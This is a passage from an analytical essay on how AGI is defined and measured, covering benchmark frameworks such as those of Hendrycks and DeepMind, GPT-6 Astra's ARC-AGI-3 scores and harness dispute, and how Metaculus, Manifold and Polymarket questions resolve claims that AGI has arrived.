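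Daniel Story, a philosopher who commented there, pointed out that the definition depends on what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it bias to object that a machine has no body. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do, they can't easily exclude it. Chen and colleagues answer the objection about bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Another philosopher, Will Conner, thought they were too quick to dismiss the idea that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. They had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent and still speak only when asked a question.

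Tim Maudlin thinks good output is never enough to show that a machine is intelligent, because a large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. In his view, we also need to know that the machine produced the output in a way appropriately similar to ours. This position is coherent and old, but it makes his verdict nearly useless to a forecaster. If no behaviour could persuade him that a machine is intelligent, his saying that AGI hasn't arrived is not evidence about what machines can do.

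In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument with some data. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict, but people were more hesitant when there was little evidence, while the models tended to be confident anyway. This difference is more useful than the one Maudlin draws because it should eventually show up in behaviour. A system that fails to detect missing evidence will make mistakes that a person would avoid.

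Quattrociocchi and colleagues' treatment of mathematics is weaker. They play down AI's proofs of open problems, partly because some had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That reason would not apply to a proof of a famous problem that many mathematicians had tried to solve. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which is partly fair, because Chen and colleagues drew up their levels in 2026, when they could already see which ones machines had reached. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't say how much reliability or independence would satisfy them, so they too could set their standard after seeing the next system.

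*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities and concludes that the answer is yes in a sense and no in a sense. I think this is correct. A forecaster can ask when machines will have each ability, and then most of the argument about the definition will no longer matter to the forecast.

### Why disagreement grows as machines get closer

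"AGI" can be a meaningful term even though people now disagree about what it covers. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains this by comparing AGI to a destination that is clear from a distance and looks vague as one approaches. A distant city looks like a single point, and people start to argue about where it begins only when they reach the suburbs. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar point in an essay that *Summits and Goalposts* quotes. Around 2006, "AGI" helped distinguish a distant goal from programs that filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. The best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

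Disagreement about whether AGI exists can grow even if nobody changes their definition. Suppose people have fixed definitions that require anywhere from 60 to 100 points of capability, spread evenly across that range. If the best machine meets the definitions of a share p of people, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2p(1 − p).

| Capability of the best machine | Share who say AGI is here | Chance that two people disagree |
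|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 25% | 38% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 75% | 38% |
| 100 or more | 100% | 0% |

Suppose machine capability is scored in points, and one forecaster sets the bar for AGI at 60 while another sets it at 100. When machines score 50, both agree that AGI has not arrived, and they may well believe they mean the same thing by it. They discover that they don't when machines reach 70 and only the first forecaster says AGI has arrived. Until then their forecasts looked comparable, although they were predicting events that could be many years apart.

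If "AGI" had been an empty term, people should have disagreed about earlier machines too. Yet hardly anyone thought Deep Blue was generally intelligent, whichever definition they preferred. Serious people now disagree about language models, which is some evidence that machines have come within the range of what people meant by the term. That evidence is weaker if people are also changing their definitions, or if companies have begun to use the word for advertising. Still, a forecaster learns something very different from hearing "AGI has not arrived" from half of the experts in 2026 than from hearing it from all of them in 1997.

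## Benchmark scores and real work: two ways of measuring arrival, and how each misleads

To forecast when machines will have an ability, a forecaster needs a way to tell whether they have it. People who rely on benchmarks tend to conclude too early that AGI has arrived, while people who use a functional definition and wait for machines to take over real work tend to conclude it too late.

### Ten domains and one percentage

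*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the proposal with thirty-three authors that Aguilera Briones described, is a good example of how researchers build a benchmark-based definition. It turns the standard of a well-educated adult into a list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

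The list has ten domains, each worth 10%, and each domain contains narrower abilities. In auditory processing, for example, transcribing speech earns up to 4% and judging musical notes up to 1%. The points add up to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
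| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores, although AI companies had released several stronger models.

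The total rose by 30 points in about two years, so a forecaster who extended the trend would expect 100% in about 2028. But the score for storing long-term memories didn't rise, and no system can total more than 90% without points in that category. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that reached 90% this way would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

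*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because strength in one domain can make up for failure in another. One way to prevent this is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for storing memories. If it earned a tenth of the marks in that domain, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%. Neither is a very good guide to how far away AGI is. But the choice between them doesn't affect whether AGI counts as having arrived, since a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100% on either.

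A score of 100% may be too strict a threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. A machine could equal most graduates in every domain and still fall short of AGI on this scale.

Their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders use the best tests available at the time and may disagree about the score. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a company to train a system for the test. But a grader in 2030 could choose harder questions than a grader in 2025 did, so the standard can move while the wording stays the same. Aguilera Briones found the same weakness. People proposing the definition can't rewrite Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but they can choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and what kind of memory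 to allow.

### Levels and profiles at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) defines capability levels by percentiles instead of points. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent AGI" must perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" requires the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. "Most tasks" is as open to argument as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter, so the levels are less exact than the percentiles make them look.

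In March 2026, a DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, proposed a way to measure progress toward it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

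For each faculty, testers would give the system a varied set of private, independently checked tasks. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. A slow system could therefore do well on all of DeepMind's faculties and still score below 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale.

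Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that counts as AGI. They describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but probably only a small minority of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024, or (1/2)¹⁰. The true share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

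With their framework, a forecaster can show more easily that AGI has not arrived than that it has. They argue that a system that lags behind people in any faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. But they also report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so in March 2026 nobody could have drawn up a reliable profile of any system.

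### Passing a test without the ability

A system can pass a test because it has seen the answers. Suppose it has memorised the answers to half of the questions and can solve 60% of the others unaided. Its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, so it qualifies as AGI under a definition with an 80% threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rewording the questions or asking similar new ones to detect this.

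OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities that had appeared in the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop. But anyone who had based a forecast on the original test would have thought there was nothing left to improve.

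A test can also have poor construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for a system's missing long-term memory by giving it a working memory large enough to hold an entire software project at once. Such a system may pass an hour-long memory test, but the larger working memory won't help it with work that builds up over weeks.

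*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards for topping a popular benchmark make these problems worse. Researchers and companies gain money and reputation from high scores even when those scores poorly predict how a system performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that even Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to resist this, do more harm than good by giving companies another prominent score to pursue.

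### Why real work lags behind ability

Functional definitions avoid many of these problems, because a machine that does somebody's job for a year has not just memorised the answers. But forecasters who rely on them learn about a new capability late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the date on which a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date on which people widely use it and the date on which it measurably changes the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing. AI can spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but people can sign up for a chatbot without reorganising their company, which they may have to do before AI raises productivity.

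Unreliability causes part of the delay. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An employer who wants an error-free result 95% of the time needs a system that gets each step right 99.7% of the time. On a test of single steps, the difference between 98% and 99.7% would look negligible.

Cost can delay adoption too. If a machine does an hour of an accountant's work for $200 and the accountant charges $50, hardly anyone will use the machine. If the machine's price halves every year, it will match the accountant's in two years.

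How much low adoption matters depends on how AGI is defined. METR's definition is based on whether AI can take over nearly all work that doesn't require a body, so low adoption shouldn't rule out AGI under that definition. But the most convincing evidence that a system can do a job is that somebody relies on it to do so, and a cautious judge may wait for that.

A forecaster can use both kinds of measurement to put limits on the date of arrival. Suppose a system passes a demanding but imperfect benchmark in 2026, and machines are doing most office work by 2032. If the system passed the benchmark too early and the work came late, the underlying ability arrived between those dates. The earlier limit doesn't hold if a badly run test hid the ability, because a system may then have had it before 2026.

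### GPT-6 Astra and the two scores

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led executives at OpenAI and NVIDIA to speak of AGI. It also shows how much can depend on how a test is run. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC tests, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

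ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information it keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Across different levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the other.

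The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. But OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Letting Sol keep its reasoning and condense its conversations tripled its score.

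Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, provided that people taking the test could use the same tools. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software around it. In this case the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, because the people who played these games remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a model that relies on its notes does not. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, because every model is tested the same way.

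ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who had completed the level. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and set goals that leave out much of the real world. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

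OpenAI's own table of results shows a similar unevenness:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra did best on mathematics and much worse on the tests that most resemble jobs. These lower scores don't show what share of real work it could do, because the tests aren't a representative sample of jobs. OpenAI's table also has no human scores, so we can't tell how Astra compares with people. If professionals scored about 60% on Agents' Last Exam, Astra's 59.3% would be human-level.

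### Which definitions Astra met

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence proposed over several decades. It found evidence on several of the abilities those tests cover, but nobody had yet tested Astra directly on others. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

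It also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The solution shows a lot about what OpenAI's systems could do by then, but it doesn't count towards a definition that requires one system to have all the abilities.

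Astra did meet a definition that the consultancy Forrester had published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says Astra builds its own software tools, learns within a session and, less reliably, collaborates. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down first. But the stage of AGI that Forrester says has arrived only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

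Forrester accuses Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, but after Astra's release he judged the system by ten tasks he had set with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system would have to complete at least eight of them, and Forrester thinks several require something closer to superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, before the paper appeared. Still, someone with two published definitions can choose whichever one the latest system fails.

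In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence didn't show that it could outperform people at most economically valuable work. That seems right under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. As of September 2026, though, nobody had measured the latest systems against the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues or against DeepMind's levels. A forecaster who hears that AGI has not arrived should therefore ask whether the latest systems failed the test or nobody had tested them.

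### Replacing a test that machines have passed

Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release, because the best systems all score near the top. In the ARC series, each version has lasted less time than the one before. The original puzzles lasted about five years. ARC Prize announced the second version in March 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of 95% on it for Astra eighteen months later. The third version lasted about six months, if one accepts results from the more generous harness.

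Sometimes a test has to be dropped because it no longer measures anything well. SWE-bench Verified tested whether AI systems could fix real software problems. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so a forecaster couldn't tell whether the scores were too high or too low.

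Replacing such a test changes the standard only if the new test demands more. To check, researchers can give both versions to the same people and the same system. Suppose people score 95% on each, but the system's score falls from 95% on the old test to 40% on the new one. The old test was probably overstating the system's ability, and the standard hasn't risen. If people's scores also fall to 60%, the new test is harder, and a definition that keeps the same pass mark has become stricter.

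By this measure, the ARC tests have partly raised the bar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, two to ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two had to solve it for it to qualify, so a puzzle could qualify even if most of them failed it. People also took longer over a typical puzzle, about 300 seconds instead of 30.

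This matters for Chollet's proposed criterion, under which AGI has arrived once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The criterion is sensible because it doesn't depend on any single test and a company can't train for tasks that don't exist yet. Astra plainly failed this criterion in September 2026. Forrester noted that Astra lost whatever it had learned while playing a game once the run ended, whereas nearly any adult can remember the rules of a game the next day.

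But Chollet's criterion works only if "easy for people" keeps its meaning. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Hardly anyone finds those easy, so a system could fail such a test and still meet the criterion. A system could also meet it without being able to do most jobs, since tasks that take people years of training aren't easy for them either.

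The criterion also depends on how hard people look. Suppose one easy task remains that machines can't do, and each team that searches for such tasks has a 30% chance of finding it. If k teams search independently, the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − 0.3)^k

This probability is 70% with one team, so a failed search is weak evidence, but it falls to about 3% with ten teams. Chollet's idea would become a fixed criterion if someone specified in advance how many teams will search, for how long, and what share of ordinary adults must be able to do a task for it to count as easy.

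### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a better test of AGI is largely beside the point. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, whereas the first nuclear weapons test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. A declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to change their plans, because AI's effects depend on how people build products with it and reorganise their work around it, which takes years or decades. If one defines AGI by those effects instead, people will recognise it only in hindsight.

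They are probably right that the day AGI arrives will be hard to notice, but people can still date it. Historians can estimate when half of a country's adults had learned to read, although nothing special happened that year, and someone could have made a good forecast of it.

Reaching some capability thresholds also changes what people do immediately. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its safety policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it strengthened its safeguards and released a version that refuses to write working attacks. The judgment concerned one dangerous ability rather than general intelligence, and OpenAI could act on it because it had a threshold for that ability.

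Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people can write clearer functional milestones than "AGI". Several already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better AI, and "Replacement AI" as one that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

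A planner learns much more from these milestones than from "AGI", and one can arrive years before another without any argument over which is the real thing. They still need careful wording, because "substantially automated" could mean that AI writes most of the code or that researchers no longer choose the experiments. The milestone about software projects is easier to define. A forecaster could require a system to complete at least eight of ten projects that would each take a skilled engineer four weeks. Reviewers who don't know who did the work would decide whether they would accept it.

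## Forecasting questions, markets and contracts that had to decide whether AGI had arrived

People who run forecasting websites and betting markets have to define AGI because they eventually have to award points or pay winners. Companies that put the word in a contract have the same problem, with far more money at stake. These rules are useful to a forecaster because people wrote them in advance and then had to follow them.

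### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, when a single AI system would be able to pass four tests. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the rules, which describe all four as easy for a typical college-educated person.

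| Test | What the system must do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Nobody has formally tested current systems this way |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% | Met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the exam pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, training condition very hard to check |
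| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game, using only the screen and ordinary controls, with less than 100 hours of play | No known formal test of a general system |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret by using common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. In 2023, Google reported that its PaLM 2 model scored 90.9% on a large set of such sentences, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A score of 600 on that section was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. Current systems are much stronger than either model.

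Outsiders can't check the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data, because developers rarely publish a full list of what they train on. They use enormous amounts of text from the internet, which probably includes more than ten of the exams, so a system could get every question right and still fail this requirement.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to collect keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. Specialised programs have found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of practice. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 makes it plausible that a general system could now do this within the 100-hour limit, but that isn't enough to resolve the question.

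The rules also require one "unified" system rather than a collection of specialised ones. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays the game. Language models can do this easily. It is less clear whether a model still counts as one system if someone writes special software to help it play. The dispute over Astra's two scores raises much the same question.

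An earlier wording used these tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus now uses them for "weakly general AI" and has a stricter question for "general AI", so a newspaper that reported both forecasts as "when AGI will arrive" would be confusing two events. The definitional drift was only in the label, which became more modest while the tests stayed nearly the same. It did not damage the forecasters' records, because they were forecasting the tests.

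### A question that can resolve to a date in the past

The question can resolve without anyone running the four tests, because a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that the system could pass them is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. An AI company could therefore have tried to settle the question with a press release, but companies have little reason to advertise that a new model can play a game from 1984, which is one of the tests.

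The rule about dates matters more to a forecaster. The question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges only decide later that it qualifies. Suppose somebody tests Astra in 2028 and it passes everything. The question would then resolve to September 2026, when Astra was first described, and everyone who had spent the next two years forecasting a future date would have been wrong.

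So forecasters have to keep some probability on past dates, because a system that already exists but hasn't been tested might qualify. Few other questions about AGI allow so explicitly for an arrival that nobody noticed.

### The contest that disappeared

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes the format of the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each spent 25 minutes exchanging messages with one chatbot and one person. A chatbot had to fool half of the judges to win silver, and none ever did. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it.

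The post calls this the hardest of the four tests because the judges are trying to expose the machine. Once they find a weakness, they can spend the rest of the conversation on it. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would pass all four tests by July 2024, and the post's writer found it hard to imagine how that could happen. The writer seems to have been right. Machines have since passed Turing tests lasting five and fifteen minutes, but those interrogators were mostly students and online workers, and a specialist with 25 minutes is harder to fool.

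The pass mark creates a further problem, which the post mentions but doesn't work out. If a chatbot imitates people perfectly, a judge can only guess, so it fools each judge half of the time. The chance that it fools at least two out of four is

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16

or 69%. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests, while a chatbot that fools only 30% of judges would win it 35% of the time. Metaculus requires a system to pass "reliably", but even a perfect one couldn't do so under the original rules.

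Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Because the contest had ended, the question resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, and none of the forecasters got a score. The question about weakly general AI survived because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, which somebody could still organise.

Somebody would have to want to run the test, though. One trader on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, sold their shares in a similar question for this reason. The trader argued that AI companies train their models not to pose as people, so an answer could come years late for lack of a willing model and a willing organiser. If there is a 25% chance each year that someone runs a proper test once a capable system exists, the chance that nobody has done so after three years is 0.75³, or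 about 42%. A forecaster could use an estimate like this for part of the miss rate.

### Why the median moved back and then forward again

In early 2020, when about 20 people had made forecasts, the median date for weakly general AI was around 2050. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median later moved to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026, by which time there were 747 forecasters. January 2026 has now passed.

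The table shows the later medians for both Metaculus questions. The March 2026 figure for general AI comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| By June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
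| After November 10, 2026 | | April 2030 |

From August 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, although AI systems were improving quickly. Most of that shift, and perhaps all of it, could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic, because each month that passes without an arrival rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median later.

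In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to dates up to January 9, 2026, and a 75% chance to dates up to June 5, 2030. Suppose the only thing they learned afterwards was that no system had passed by January 9. They would cross out the first 25% and divide what remained in half, so their new median would be the date at which the old running total reached

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

This date lies between the old median of April 2027 and June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those two dates, the new median would be November 2028, or somewhat earlier if users thought 2027 likelier than 2030. By June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of June 23, 2028. Forecasters had moved their median later by about as much as the passing of time required, or a little less.

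Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for general AI moved four months earlier. If forecasters had come to doubt AI progress as a whole, both medians should have moved later. Ruling out a few months shifts a forecast centred on 2027 a lot and one centred on 2033 very little, so one would expect this pattern without any general loss of confidence.

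Changes in the crowd probably explain little of the retreat, since the number of forecasters grew only from 1,674 to about 1,700. They could still have contributed, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight and a small group of active users can move the median. Such changes may have mattered much more in the early years, when the crowd grew from 20 people to 747.

Untested clauses and strict readings fit the evidence better because they help explain why the dates kept passing without a resolution. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market linked to the Metaculus question, one trader bet on No specifically because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. Someone with that view could be very impressed by language models and still expect a long wait. Their later median would be a forecast of when the question's video game and formal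 requirements will be met, and a reader who took it as a forecast about machine ability would be misled.

Sometime between July and October 2026, the Metaculus median moved back up to September 3, 2027, almost ten months earlier than the June median. Non-arrival can't have caused this, since it only pushes the median later. Forecasters must have seen something encouraging, read the tests more generously or joined with more optimistic views (there were about 1,800 forecasters by then). The timing of the change is too vague to credit Astra, which came out in September. Forecasts for general AI also moved earlier, by more than two years, so the optimism wasn't confined to one set of rules.

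### The stricter question

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges who try to expose the machine. It must also answer expert-level questions in many subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews and, with suitable robotic hardware, follow written instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car.

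The model car requirement greatly changes what the forecast means. An AI system that could do every office job in the world would not qualify if robot hands were still too clumsy. METR's definition, which leaves out physical work, would have counted it as AGI long before. The harder question's tasks also only have to be possible for "at least some humans", whereas a typical graduate should find the easier question's tests easy.

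Even so, some people consider the stricter question too lenient. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it is at 76%. That figure is weak evidence, because the market was tiny and its resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. But the creator's worry is reasonable, since a rigid system that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still pass every test on the list.

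Matthew Barnett, who wrote the general AI question, later decided that an earlier attempt to define AGI was out of date and wrote a new question based entirely on a harder Turing test. The conversation must last at least two hours. Both the judges and the people competing with the machine must be experts on how AI systems fail, and all must try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human competitors.

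Barnett's pass mark removes most of the luck that spoiled the Loebner contest. In one of his examples, five people compete with the machine and each judge names one suspect, so each judge would suspect a perfect imitator only one time in six. With four judges, the chance that at least two of them suspect a person instead is 98%, compared with 69% under the Loebner rules. But a machine can also pass when judges detect it fairly often. If each judge had a 40% chance of picking it out, more than twice as good as guessing, it would still pass 82% of the time.

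Barnett's Metaculus question resolves only when someone publishes a credible report of a successful test. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* includes a market that refers to his criteria but resolves to the year in which a system "exists which is capable of passing". If a capable system appeared in 2027 but nobody organised the test until 2031, the Manifold market would resolve to 2027 and the Metaculus question to 2031. Manifold traders are therefore closer to forecasting when such a system will exist, though Metaculus users are forecasting an event that somebody can check.

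The same trade-off appears in *Forecasting AGI*, a post that compares Metaculus and Manifold. It describes a Manifold question that defines AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. *Forecasting AGI* calls this definition more subjective than Metaculus's list but closer to what AGI means. That seems fair. People will usually agree on whether a machine has built a toy Ferrari, one of the tasks on Metaculus's list, but hardly anyone cares whether it can.

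### Betting on an announcement

Other markets depend on a company announcing AGI rather than on a test of machines. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* pays $1 a share if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI, and nothing otherwise. A share cost 14 cents at one point, which implies a chance of about 14%. To settle the contract, Polymarket relies mainly on information from OpenAI, but also on "a consensus of credible reporting".

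Kalshi, an American exchange, runs a similar contract. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed April 2026 prices that implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The rules only require OpenAI to announce AGI, although the contract's title is about achieving it.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI is stricter about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Traders still gave a 71% chance, at one point, of such an announcement before 2030. Metaculus's latest median for general AI, April 2030, implies a somewhat lower chance that a machine will pass its strict tests before 2030. The two forecasts come from different groups, and perhaps different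 months, but they suggest that many people expect a company to announce AGI before machines can meet Metaculus's criteria.

So far, bets against an announcement have done well. In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim to have developed AGI that year. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release resolved as No. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists trades in Polymarket's earlier contract at a tenth of a cent for Yes, after about a thousand people had traded it.

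On September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came much closer to declaring that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing for Astra, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

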